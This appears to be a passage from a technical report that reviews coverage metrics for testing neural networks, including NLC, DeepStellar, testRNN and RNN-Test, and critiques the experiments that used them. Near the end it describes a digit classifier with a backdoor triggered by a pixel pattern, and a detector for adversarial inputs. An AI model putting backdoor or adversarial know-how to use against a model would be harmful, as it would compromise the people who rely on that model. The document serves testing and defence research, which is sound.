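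All three versions need training data. The likelihood and distance-ratio versions compare each test input with every stored training example. Yuan and colleagues report that the distance-ratio version took over 12 hours for one test suite on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The Mahalanobis version stores averages for each class and is faster, but its memory use grows with the number of classes and the square of the number of neurons.

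### NLC and the case against thresholds

Yuan and colleagues object to thresholds, sections and buckets because these discard information about how continuous outputs are distributed. A few inputs from one class can activate every neuron in a layer, after which inputs from other classes cannot increase the layer's neuron coverage. Boundary coverage does not detect an unusual combination of outputs if each output lies within its neuron's individual range. Neurons in a layer also tend to vary together, which cannot be measured by checking each neuron separately.

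The results depend heavily on settings that have no established selection method. For an image classifier, Yuan and colleagues measured how much a test set added to the neuron coverage achieved by the training data. It added 0.026% with a threshold of 0.25 and 2.15% with a threshold of 0.75.

Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs in a layer spread and how strongly they vary together. For neurons $i$ and $j$, the covariance over the test suite is

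$$
c_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\bigr]
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. When $i = j$, it is the variance of one neuron. NLC adds up the absolute values within each layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons $m_l$ in that layer, and sums over the layers:

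$$
\mathrm{NLC}(T) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |c_{ij}|
$$

In the three-neuron example, NLC is 1.41 for the first three inputs and 1.52 with the fourth. It would rise much further if a fifth input raised A to 50, but boundary and strong-activation coverage would stay the same. NLC can also rise when outputs stay within their usual ranges. In an illustration by Yuan and colleagues, a few unusual points between existing clusters raised a layer's total from 13.2 to 13.4, while a new cluster raised it to 14.6.

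NLC has no threshold to choose and can run without training data, although a tester can use training data to set the starting covariances. An input contributes if it increases total coverage, and it does not have to trigger a particular new internal event.

### What a coverage metric should satisfy

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, accept that thresholds discard the shape of the outputs, but argue that NLC lacks properties that a coverage metric needs. Adding tests should never lower the score $f$, so if every test in $X$ is also in $Y$, then $f(X) \le f(Y)$. The order of the tests should not affect the score, and the score should have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much testing remains.

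If a coverage metric is the percentage of conditions met from a fixed list, adding tests can't lower it, because no later test can undo a condition that has been met. The order of the tests doesn't change which conditions are met. The maximum is 100%, though a test suite can't reach it if some conditions are impossible to meet in practice.

| Metric | What raises the score | Training data | Maximum |
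|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron passes the threshold for the first time | No | 100% |
| k-multisection | An output falls in an empty section of the training range | Yes | 100% |
| Boundary | An output passes a neuron's upper or lower training limit for the first time | Yes | 100% |
| Strong activation | An output passes a neuron's upper training limit for the first time | Yes | 100% |
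| Sign-sign | Two inputs produce the required sign changes for a new pair of neurons | No | 100% |
| Surprise | A surprise value falls in an empty bucket | Yes | 100% |
| NLC | The total of the absolute covariances increases | Optional | None |

NLC can fall when the tester adds inputs. Kim and colleagues give the example of one neuron with outputs of +10 and −10 for two tests. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

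Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and proposed updating the score only when it increases. The same four tests can then get different scores depending on their order. If the tester starts with +10 and −10, the score is 100, and +5 and −5 are discarded. If the tester starts with +5 and −5, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

Testers can use the version that ignores order if they accept that its value can fall. The other version, which Ren and colleagues call NLC+, never falls, but they warn that its sensitivity to order adds some randomness to results on transformers.

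Kim and colleagues measured how test order affects the coverage scores of three image classifiers on two datasets, shuffling each test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest score, as a share of the highest, ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and from 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These are the extremes of 20 runs, so the typical difference between two orders is smaller. Fixing the order removed the variation, but the score still depends on which order was arbitrarily chosen. A difference of a few per cent between two ImageNet test suites is therefore weak evidence that one covers more than the other.

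Covariances can fall even when new tests are clearly different from the old ones. Suppose two neurons rise together, giving the output pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). NLC for this layer is 0.67. If we add (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), where one neuron falls as the other rises, NLC drops to 0.33 because the positive and negative relationships cancel. If the score could only increase, all three additions would be discarded, although two of them show a relationship that the first group lacked.

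Summing absolute values also discards some of the shape information that NLC was meant to keep. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, each with variance 4. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third, with covariances of 1. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values total 16 in both cases. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that the determinant is slower to compute and does not solve the problems with order or the missing maximum. It would also be zero for any layer with a neuron that never varied.

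Another problem is that NLC adds up the layers, so one layer can dominate the total. In every network that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer contributed over 89%. Covariance depends on the scale of the outputs, so doubling every output in a layer quadruples that layer's contribution. The last layer in these classifiers produces the scores for the labels, so NLC mostly measured how widely those scores varied, and the earlier layers had little effect on it. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, although one test suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

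NLC can still be used to choose between inputs during test generation, where a tester needs only to know which input raises the score, but it is much less useful for deciding when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues think a continuous metric with all the required properties might be possible, perhaps one that measures the volume of the output space that the tests reach.

### Full coverage and correct behaviour

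A test suite can achieve full coverage on a model that still makes mistakes. Pei and colleagues' test set of 10,000 PDF files activated every neuron in three malware detectors, but each detector misclassified roughly 350 to 385 of the files (96.2% to 96.5% accuracy). Starting from 2,000 of those files, *DeepXplore* generated between 789 and 1,253 inputs per detector on which the detectors disagreed, so at least one detector must have been wrong on each input.

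Stricter conditions do not change this. Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten networks that classify digits, all at least 97% accurate. For the two networks where the tests reached 100% sign-sign coverage, 9.4% and 12.0% of the test pairs were adversarial. They also found that a few of the harmless inputs from the same experiment were enough for high neuron coverage, so a tester who ran only those inputs would have seen a high score and no failures.

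Coverage formulas do not use the correct label, so the tester still needs an oracle to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even with a perfect oracle, testing one input that meets a coverage condition reveals little about the many others that would meet it.

Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so it can miss failures that depend on several neurons activating together. Pei and colleagues motivate the metric with a network that might mistake a face with a red nose for a car, because ordinary images rarely activate its "nose" and "red" neurons together. But an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without testing the combination. In a sentiment classifier, one review containing "not" and another containing "awesome" could likewise activate every neuron that responds to either word without testing "not awesome".

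Testing every combination is impractical, because 100 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10^30 possible patterns. Testing one input per pattern would also be insufficient, because two inputs with the same pattern can receive different labels. In a ReLU network, each label's score is a linear function of the input as long as the pattern stays the same, but the label with the highest score can still change. Testing one input therefore does not show that the network classifies the other correctly.

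## Coverage metrics for recurrent networks

Neuron coverage does not record when a unit becomes active. The timing matters in a recurrent network because the label depends on how the state develops. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a unit outputs 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 over the three words of one text, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 over the words of another. The unit counts as covered in both cases, although it is active at the second word of one text and the first word of the other.

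In 2018, researchers began proposing metrics based on the recurrent state instead. Three main families followed, named after their tools: DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test. Only the testRNN researchers tried theirs on film-review and video classifiers. The others used handwritten digits, speech recognition and text-generation models. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the few coverage metrics used for language tasks had been tested only on recurrent networks. Metrics based on the recurrent state cannot be applied directly to transformers, which have no such state.

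### Why neuron coverage fits badly

Neuron coverage is very easy to satisfy in a recurrent network. In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied it to a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. The model had two recurrent layers and read ten words at a time. They counted a layer's whole hidden state at each step as one neuron, so the model had only 20 neurons. Four inputs or fewer reached 100% coverage, even with a threshold of 0.5.

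A finer count gives a similar result. Huang and colleagues counted every entry of the hidden state separately, and an entry only had to exceed the threshold of 0 at one step of one input to count as covered. They generated 5,000 test inputs from 100 seeds that all had the same label, and these inputs reached 100% neuron coverage on the film-review and video models and 93% on the digit model.

A high threshold can be just as uninformative. Huang and colleagues set the limit for strong-activation coverage at 0.7. If this limit is applied directly to the outputs, the metric is the same as neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.7. On the film-review model, the score was then 1% whether the seeds were all from one class or included both positive and negative reviews. This threshold, like the lower one, did not distinguish between the two test suites.

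Guo, Zhao and colleagues also argue that the narrow range of hidden values limits metrics that divide a neuron's range into sections. The narrowness itself shouldn't matter, since a tester can cut any range into 1,000 sections. The tests filled only 29% to 37% of the sections on the film-review model because the values clustered in a small part of the range.

Unrolling the network and keeping a separate count for each step keeps track of time. However, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepCruiser*, the earliest set of coverage metrics designed for recurrent networks, that inputs of different lengths produce unrolled networks with different numbers of layers, so the total number of neurons is not fixed. Padding every text to the same length makes the total constant, but the steps still lack the settled role that a layer has in an image network, such as detecting edges. Step 460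 of an unrolled text classifier may process "the" in one review and "awful" in the next.

Another approach adds time to neuron coverage. The 2025 survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues describes one such metric for networks that control machines. It counts the neurons that stay active for a set duration, but still treats each neuron separately.

### DeepStellar: a map of states

Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, simplify the network's states into a map and measure how much of the map the tests visit. The tester builds it in four steps:

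1. Run the training data through the network and save the state vector after every step.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and keep the top $k$ directions.
3. Cut each direction into $m$ equal intervals. This divides the space into $m^k$ boxes, and all the state vectors in one box count as one abstract state.
4. Count the moves from each box to the next. The probability of a transition is its share of all the moves out of that box.

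The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Let $\hat S_M$ and $\hat\delta_M$ be the states and transitions that occurred in training, and $\hat S_T$ and $\hat\delta_T$ those that occur in the tests. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are

$$
\mathrm{BSCov}(T) = \frac{|\hat S_T \cap \hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|}, \qquad \mathrm{BTCov}(T) = \frac{|\hat\delta_T \cap \hat\delta_M|}{|\hat\delta_M|}
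$$

In an example from the paper, the training sequences pass through four boxes, A, B, C and D. Every move out of A goes to B. Moves out of B go to A, B, C and D, each with probability 1/4. Every move out of D stays in D, and no training sequence continues after C. The map therefore has four states and six transitions.

Suppose the first test input follows the path A, B, C. It covers three of the four states (75%) and two of the six transitions (33%). A second input follows A, B, D, D. State coverage rises to 100%, but transition coverage reaches only 67%, because neither input takes the network from B back to A or keeps it in B.

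Weighted versions give some states or transitions more weight than others. By default, a state's weight is its frequency in training and a transition's weight is its probability. In the example, the six probabilities add up to 3 and the two inputs cover transitions whose probabilities total 2.5, so weighted transition coverage is 83%. A tester looking for unusual behaviour can reverse the weights so that rare states and transitions count more.

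A fifth metric, $n$-step boundary coverage, applies to boxes that the training data never reached but that lie within distance $n$ of a box it did reach. The metric is the share of these boxes that the tests visit. The distance between two boxes is the number of intervals that separate them, summed over the $k$ directions.

None of the five metrics increases when an input causes a new transition between known states. If a third input follows A, B, C, D, its transition from C to D never occurred in training, but every score stays the same. An input that visits known states in an unusual order can therefore leave coverage unchanged, even though transition coverage is supposed to capture order.

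The scores depend strongly on how fine the grid is. The table shows how much of the map Du and colleagues covered with 100 unaltered test inputs for each model.

| Model | Directions kept | Intervals per direction | States in map | States covered | Transitions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit LSTM | 3 | 5 | 109 | 71.6% | 32.1% |
| Digit LSTM | 3 | 10 | 632 | 54.6% | 15.1% |
| Speech model | 3 | 10 | 595 | 67.9% | 23.5% |
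| Speech model | 6 | 10 | 65,550 | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| Speech model | 6 | 20 | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

A coarse grid puts very different states in the same box, while a fine one leaves too few examples in each box to estimate probabilities. With six directions and 40 intervals, the digit LSTM's map had 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 transitions per state, so it mostly recorded individual paths through the training data.

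Huang and colleagues object that nobody knows how faithfully the Markov chain represents the original network. Two states in one box may lead to different labels, yet a test that visits one counts as covering both.

Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, argue that a fixed grid and principal component analysis can each lose important patterns. They group the state vectors with k-means clustering, which sets the boundaries by where the vectors lie. To check the groups, they measure purity, the share of sequences whose predicted label matches the most common label in the group containing their final state vector. Du and colleagues had considered clustering too computationally demanding for large models.

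DeepCover's six coverage metrics concern only the state in which a sequence ends:

- One counts the groups where training sequences ended and test sequences also end.
- Two count combinations of an end group and a predicted label from training, either equally or weighted by how common they were.
- One gives more weight to combinations that were rare or absent in training.
- One counts groups that training sequences passed through but never ended in.
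- One counts end states too far from any existing group.

These metrics are closely tied to the classifier's decision, but they ignore the path the network took to reach it. Two reviews that end in the same group with the same label count as equivalent, even if only one contains a negation.

### testRNN: gates, jumps and curves

Huang and colleagues reduce each vector in an LSTM to one or two numbers and follow those numbers over time. For the hidden state $h_t$, they add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately:

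$$
\xi_t^+ = \sum_{j:\,h_t(j)>0} h_t(j), \qquad \xi_t^- = \sum_{j:\,h_t(j)<0} h_t(j)
$$

Boundary coverage looks for extreme values at each step. It can use any of the LSTM's internal vectors, but the experiments used the average entry of the forget gate, $\bar f_t$. The tester rescales it so that the lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $N$ is this rescaling, the condition for step $t$ is

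$$
N(\bar f_t) \ge \alpha_{\max}
$$

with $\alpha_{\max}$ set at 0.8. An input that meets it makes the LSTM keep an unusually large share of its memory at that step. The general definition also has a condition for unusually low values.

Step-wise coverage looks for jumps in the hidden state. The size of a jump is

$$
\Delta_t = |\xi_t^+ - \xi_{t-1}^+| + |\xi_t^- - \xi_{t-1}^-|
$$

and the condition for step $t$ is $N(\Delta_t) \ge \alpha_{SC}$, with $\alpha_{SC}$ set at 0.6. Suppose the hidden state changes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.6, 0.1). The positive sum rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the negative sum falls from −0.2 to −0.6, so the jump is 0.8. A single sum over all the entries would have stayed at 0.4. However, if the first and third entries swap values, giving (0.1, −0.2, 0.5), the jump is zero although the state has clearly changed.

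Temporal coverage describes how the state develops over a longer period. It takes the curve $\xi_t = |\xi_t^+ + \xi_t^-|$ over a chosen window of steps and converts it into a short string of symbols using symbolic aggregate approximation. The experiments used five segments and three symbols.

As an invented example, suppose the window has ten steps, and the segment averages in the training data have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The tester splits the curve into five segments of two steps, averages each one, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The symbols a, b and c stand for low, middle and high values, and cuts at about −0.43 and 0.43 make them equally likely under a normal distribution.

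| Steps | Values of $\xi_t$ | Average | Standardised | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | a |
| 3–4 | 2.9, 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | c |
| 5–6 | 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | b |
| 7–8 | 1.5, 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.7 | a |
| 9–10 | 1.9, 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 | b |

The input produces the string acbab. Each of the five positions can hold one of three letters, so there are $3^5 = 243$ possible strings. Temporal coverage is the share of these strings that the tests produce. This input covers one, or 0.4%. A test suite needs at least 243 inputs to reach 100%.

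The curve discards the sign of the sum, so states with sums of 2 and −2 get the same symbol. An earlier version, in the tool paper by Huang and colleagues, avoided this by building separate strings from the positive and negative sums.

### RNN-Test: leading units and cell ranges

The two metrics by Guo, Zhao and colleagues need no training data. Hidden state coverage counts the hidden units that have the largest value in their vector. In a language model, the largest entry often has a strong influence on which word comes next, so the aim is for every unit to take that role at some point. If the network has $L$ layers with $E$ units each and reads $T$ steps, and the tester runs inputs in batches of $B$, the metric is

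$$
\mathrm{HS} = \frac{|\{(t,l,b,i) : \text{unit } i \text{ is the largest in layer } l \text{ at step } t \text{ of batch position } b\}|}{T \times L \times B \times E}
$$

A layer of four units that reads three words has 12 combinations of unit and step. With one input per batch, if the units with the largest values at the three steps are 2, 2 and 4 for the first input, coverage is 3/12, or 25%. If they are 2, 3 and 1 for the second input, two combinations are new and coverage rises to 5/12.

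The score is useful only if it accumulates over runs in this way. Every vector has one largest entry (barring ties), so a single batch always scores $1/E$, whatever the inputs. In a layer of 1,000 units, each batch adds at most 0.1%, which helps explain why the reported values were always very low. Counting batch positions separately also makes the score depend on how the tester groups the inputs, which has nothing to do with the network's behaviour.

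Cell state coverage applies only to LSTMs. It passes each entry of the cell state through tanh, divides the range from −1 to 1 into five sections and reports the share of entries in each section. In the LSTM example at the start of the report, one entry of the cell state fell from 0.8 to 0.42, which tanh maps to 0.66 and 0.40. If the sections have equal widths, 0.66 is in the top section (0.6 to 1) and 0.40 is in the one below it. In the experiments, most values were in the central section and few were near −1 or 1.

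Both metrics count each step separately, so they record when something happened but not what came before it. A test suite could make every unit the largest at every step and still miss a particular sequence of largest units.

The definitions don't support Huang and colleagues' description of these metrics as special cases of their boundary coverage. Boundary coverage tests the sum or average of a whole vector, which doesn't determine which unit is largest or where a single entry lies.

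### Thresholds, symbols and time windows

Suppose the rescaled jumps at five steps are 0.2, 0.65, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.3. Step-wise coverage is 3/5 with a threshold of 0.4, 2/5 with 0.6 and 1/5 with 0.8. Lower thresholds make the conditions easier to meet, so a tester who stops at a target score will generate fewer inputs. The rescaling uses the highest value in the training data, so a single extreme example can make the threshold harder to reach for every other input.

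The number of symbols matters even more. With five segments, two symbols give 32 possible strings, three give 243 and four give 1,024. With two symbols divided at zero, the example curve becomes abbab, which loses the difference between its high second segment and its middling third one. A test suite that scores 80% with two symbols may therefore be much less varied than one that scores 40% with four.

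The window determines which part of the input counts toward the score. Huang and colleagues used rows 4 to 24 of the 28 rows in a digit image, steps 400 to 500 of the 500 in a film review, and the first 11 frames of a video. Their film-review model pads short reviews with zeros at the start, so the last steps are most likely to contain real words. Extending the window to all 500 steps would add conditions that short reviews can hardly meet. With the chosen window, though, the first 399 words of a long review have no direct effect on the score.

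The window length and the number of segments together set the level of detail. In the film-review experiments, each symbol represented the average over about 20 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that "not" changed the network's behaviour for five to ten steps, so averaging could easily hide the effect of a negation.

The string also depends on where each segment begins. Adding a word with a value of 2.5 to the end of the example text moves the earlier values one step left and drops the first one from the window. The string changes from acbab to bcbab, although the network processed the original words exactly as before. Some of the temporal coverage gained by inserting words may come from such shifts.

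### Is temporal coverage the strongest?

Huang and colleagues rank the metrics by strength, calling metric A weaker than metric B if no test suite can score lower on A than on B. They claim that temporal coverage is stronger than boundary, step-wise and neuron coverage, and that neither boundary nor step-wise coverage is stronger than the other. They also rank DeepStellar's state coverage below boundary coverage, and its transition coverage below step-wise coverage.

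They derive the ranking for unspecified "ideal parameter settings" and say that it need not hold for other settings, including their own.

The claim makes most sense for full coverage. Suppose temporal and boundary coverage measure the same quantity over five steps, and each step has its own symbol (a, b or c), where c means that the value exceeds the boundary threshold. A suite that produces all 243 strings must produce ccccc, so it also exceeds the threshold at every step. With partial coverage, however, boundary coverage, the supposedly weaker metric, can have the lower score even when the settings match perfectly. Tests that produce every string made of a and b, but none with a c, reach 32/243 (13%) temporal coverage and 0% boundary coverage.

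Comparing different quantities creates a further problem. The jump of 0.8 in the earlier example left the sum of all the entries unchanged, so temporal coverage based on that sum would miss the jump no matter how many symbols it used.

The experimental scores also often contradict the ranking. If the ranking held, temporal coverage would never be higher than the other two scores in the same row.

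| Test suite | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 seeds | 43% | 14% | 34% |
| Digits, 10,000 randomly changed inputs | 57% | 52% | 66% |
| Film reviews, 200 seeds | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Film reviews, 10,000 randomly changed inputs | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| Video, 200 seeds | 52% | 53% | 11% |
| Video, 10,000 randomly changed inputs | 82% | 90% | 31% |

Only the video model fits, and even for that model, inputs generated from a single class of clips scored 16% on temporal coverage and zero on the other two metrics.

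The results also do not support ranking DeepStellar's metrics above or below testRNN's, because each family exposed gaps that the other missed. On the digit model, a suite that achieved 100% on all three testRNN metrics covered only 78% of DeepStellar's states and 64% of its transitions. A suite generated to raise DeepStellar's transition coverage covered 82% of the states and 63% of the transitions, but scored only 10%, 24% and 20% on testRNN's boundary, step-wise and temporal coverage.

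Huang and colleagues suggest that some of DeepStellar's conditions may be impossible to meet. But every condition in basic state and transition coverage, as Du and colleagues define them, can be met, because some training input has already met it. Small changes to 100 seeds may still not be enough to meet them all.

Comparisons with neuron coverage need similar care. Huang and colleagues reduced a film-review test suite to the fewest inputs that kept 100% neuron coverage, and the reduced suite had 2% temporal coverage. But each input can produce only one of the 243 strings, so a very small suite will always score low on temporal coverage. The result shows how few inputs neuron coverage requires, but gives little evidence of how varied those inputs are.

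### Reading a model step by step

A tester can also use these metrics to see which parts of an input the network reacts to. Huang and colleagues ran 2,000 test inputs and counted how often each step met the boundary and step-wise conditions.

For the digit model, the counts reflected the layout of the images. The top rows are usually blank, and the network gradually discarded what it had stored from them. Its hidden state began to change sharply when it reached the rows containing the digit, and changed less towards the bottom. In the tool paper's version of this plot, Huang and colleagues note that the fourth step met the conditions especially often and may contribute more to the classification.

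They conclude that the top half of an image is usually enough to recognise the digit. The counts are consistent with this but don't establish it. An 8 and a 9 can both start with a closed loop, and a small change to the state near the bottom may be all that separates them. Blanking out the lower rows and measuring accuracy would test this directly. The size of a jump is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because the output layer gives some directions in the hidden state much more weight than others.

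For film reviews, the counts rose over the 500 steps, probably because most reviews were much shorter than that and began with padding. Huang and colleagues therefore selected 2,000 reviews of more than 50 words and examined the last 50 steps. The conditions were met at seemingly random positions. Their explanation is that words expressing an opinion can appear anywhere in a review.

Counts by position are therefore not very useful for text. The curve for a single review is more informative. In the paper's example, "like", "horrible" and "fun" caused larger jumps in the state than "movie", "really" and "had". A tester could group these jumps by word instead of position and look for neutral words that cause unexpectedly large ones.

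Du and colleagues use DeepStellar's map to compare two inputs, dividing the number of states that both visit by the number that either visits, and doing the same for transitions. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", the similarity was 0.71 for states and 0.64 for transitions, and the two paths clearly separated later on. Plotting a film review and its perturbed version in the same way could show at which word their paths separate, and whether they rejoin before the network assigns a label.

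## Experiments that add perturbed inputs to a test suite

A coverage metric can help testers find failures only if the inputs that make a model fail also trigger new behaviour inside it. The simplest way to check this is to measure a test suite's coverage, add inputs of one type and measure again. If adversarial inputs raise the score after benign perturbed inputs have stopped raising it, they must have met coverage conditions that the earlier inputs missed.

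The increase in coverage from each group of inputs depends on the order in which the tester adds them. Suppose the benign inputs for a film-review model produce 150 of the 243 strings in temporal coverage, the adversarial inputs produce 70, and the two groups share 50. If the tester adds the benign inputs first, the adversarial ones contribute 20 new strings. In the opposite order, the adversarial inputs contribute 70 and the benign ones still add 100. A rise in coverage when adversarial inputs are added last shows that they reached something new, but not that they are better at reaching new behaviour than benign inputs.

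### The four testRNN models

The main experiment of this kind is in the testRNN paper by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), which first appeared as *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used four LSTM models.

| Model | Input | Test result | Steps measured | Oracle radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 28 rows of an image | 98.7% accuracy | 4 to 24 | 0.01 |
| IMDB film reviews | 500 words, padded if shorter | 86.2% accuracy | 400 to 500 | 0.05 |
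| Molecules | A string of symbols | Error of 0.63 | 60 to 80 | None |
| UCF101 video | Features of each frame | 88.6% accuracy | 1 to 11 | 0.1 |

The digit model has two LSTM layers, and the film-review model has one. The molecule model predicts lipophilicity, how readily a substance dissolves in fat, so its result is a root-mean-square error rather than an accuracy. Huang and colleagues altered the reviews and molecule strings as described earlier, and added random noise to the digit images and video frames.

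The oracle settings leave some doubt about which inputs counted as adversarial. A Euclidean distance of 0.01 across the 784 pixels of a digit image would typically change each pixel by less than a tenth of a grey level, which should almost never alter the label. Elsewhere in the paper, the adversarial digits found by random changes have an average perturbation of 1.18, but the figure for digits is 0.006 in another table. The adversarial reviews average 0.136, against a radius of 0.05. Huang and colleagues probably used different scales for these figures, but they don't explain the scales. For molecules, they say that classification alone decides whether an input is adversarial, although this model outputs a number and has no classes.

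### The coverage curves

Huang and colleagues collected a set of benign perturbed inputs and a set of adversarial inputs. They plotted coverage as they added the benign inputs to the test suite. When coverage became hard to raise further, they switched to the adversarial inputs, and coverage on the testRNN metrics rose again in every plot.

The clearest case was temporal coverage on the film-review model. The curve had nearly levelled off with benign reviews, then rose steeply when the adversarial reviews were added. Many of the adversarial reviews produced strings that no earlier input had, which means their hidden states followed new patterns over about the last 100 steps.

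For video, Huang and colleagues report only that coverage rose further, and they don't describe a change of slope like the one for film reviews. Boundary and step-wise coverage each have one condition per step, so an 11-frame window gives each about 11 conditions. Meeting one more condition raises the score by about nine percentage points, so a few clips could produce a visible jump.

The video noise also reaches the LSTM only after the image network has processed each frame. An adversarial clip can therefore cause an error in the image network while the LSTM responds normally to the misleading features. Huang and colleagues say temporal coverage was hard to raise on this model because of the position of the noise.

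### Possible causes of the increase

The film-review curve is hard to explain by the number of inputs alone, because it should have stayed nearly flat if the adversarial reviews had behaved like additional benign ones. This assumes that both groups came from the same seed reviews, which Huang and colleagues don't specify. If the benign inputs came from 50 reviews and the adversarial ones from 50 others, the new reviews could have produced new strings whether or not the model misclassified them.

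In the plots without a clear change of slope, some or all of the rise could have come from running more tests. A curve can look flat while rare conditions remain unmet. For example, if one benign input in 2,000 produces a certain string, there is a 61% chance that none of 1,000 benign inputs will produce it.

The adversarial inputs may also differ more from the originals than the benign ones do. Editing ten words of a review disturbs the hidden state in more places than editing two, and is more likely to change the label. The larger edits could therefore raise coverage even if misclassification itself had no connection with new internal patterns. Huang and colleagues don't compare how large the changes are in the two groups.

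Misclassification might affect coverage because the output layer computes the label from the LSTM's output, so a review whose label has changed must leave the LSTM in a different final state than its seed did. But earlier tests may already have covered that state. For example, a negative review that the model labels positive may produce a final state similar to those of ordinary positive reviews.

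To isolate the effect of misclassification, a tester would need benign inputs made from the same seeds with equally large changes. Ren and colleagues' comparison of erroneous inputs with merely noisy ones comes closer to this than the testRNN curves do.

### Seeds from one class or several

In another testRNN experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the classes of the seeds. They generated 5,000 tests from 100 seeds for each digit, film-review and video suite, so differences in suite size can't explain the results.

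| Model | Classes among the seeds | Neuron | Multisection | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 93% | 65% | 10% | 43% | 38% |
| Digits | 10 | 100% | 88% | 95% | 86% | 79% |
| Film reviews | 1 | 100% | 29% | 23% | 45% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 100% | 37% | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Video | 1 | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Video | 10 | 100% | 76% | 58% | 58% | 67% |

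Boundary coverage was zero when the video seeds came from one class. None of the 5,000 tests pushed the average forget gate to 80% of its training range at any of the measured frames. Boundary coverage was 58% when the seeds came from ten classes. Neuron coverage was 100% in both cases, so it could not distinguish a suite of one action from a suite of ten.

Huang and colleagues conclude that neuron-level metrics are less sensitive to the variety of classes. That is clearly true of neuron coverage, but multisection coverage on the video model rose from 47% to 76%, while step-wise coverage on film reviews rose by only nine percentage points.

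They treat each label as a separate function of the network and conclude that their metrics approximate how many functions a suite has tested. But a tester can find out how many classes a suite contains by counting the labels of the seeds. A coverage metric would be more useful if it revealed variety within a class, such as the difference between negative reviews with and without negation. This experiment did not test whether the metrics do that.

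The seed results also suggest another explanation for the rise in the coverage curves. The model gives an adversarial input a different label from its seed, so the input's hidden state may have moved into a region that ordinary inputs of the other class occupy. If the benign film reviews were all positive, adversarial reviews that the model labelled negative could have raised coverage just by entering that region, and a single set of ordinary negative reviews might have done the same. Huang and colleagues don't report the classes of the inputs used for the curves.

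### Inputs with a backdoor trigger

The backdoor experiment has a better control because it runs the same images through two digit-recognition networks, one clean and one with the backdoor described earlier, triggered by a small pattern of pixels. For the digits 0, 6 and 9, Huang and colleagues measured the coverage of the training images, then added either clean test images or test images with the pattern.

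Clean test images changed none of the scores in the compromised network. Images with the pattern raised two of the three metrics:

| Digit | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% → 39% | 18% → 25% | 30% → 33% |
| 6 | 25% → 25% | 18% → 21% | 60% → 63% |
| 9 | 7% → 7% | 18% → 21% | 27% → 29% |

In the clean network, both sets of test images raised temporal coverage for the digit 0 from 16% to 17% and left everything else unchanged. The pattern therefore raised coverage only in the network that had learned to respond to it. This is the strongest evidence from testRNN that a perturbation can trigger internal behaviour that a large set of ordinary inputs does not.

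The increases were small. The step-wise scores match a count over all 28 rows of the image, so a rise from 18% to 25% means two more rows, and a rise to 21% means one. Boundary coverage was the same for the networks, so a tester who relied on that metric would have missed the backdoor.

The baseline was also narrow because it contained training images of only one digit at a time. When the compromised network gives a 0 the attacker's label, its hidden state may pass through a region that is normal for the digit with that label. Training images of all ten digits might already have covered that region. Repeating the measurement with all ten digits in the baseline would show whether the backdoor produces patterns that ordinary images do not.

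The experiment also does not show how to find a backdoor, because the tester needs images that contain the trigger. Anyone who has those images can run them through the network and see that it always outputs the same label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result confirms only that their metrics are sensitive to such inputs in an attacked model, and that accurate detection would require more refined metrics.

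### State traces in DeepStellar

Du and colleagues used their DeepStellar map to test whether the path of an adversarial input looks different from the paths of ordinary inputs with the same predicted label. If it does, a system could flag the input while in use. For digit images, their detector works as follows:

1. It records the label that the network gives to a new image.
2. It retrieves training images with that label from a stored set of 50 per digit.
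3. It compares the states or transitions that the new image visits with those of each stored image, and averages the similarities.
4. A simple classifier, trained on ordinary and adversarial examples, decides whether the average is suspicious.

Because a speech recogniser has no fixed list of labels, Du and colleagues turned the network's transcript back into audio with a text-to-speech service and compared this synthetic speech with the original recording. An adversarial recording that sounds like one sentence but is transcribed as another should then follow a different path from the synthetic speech.

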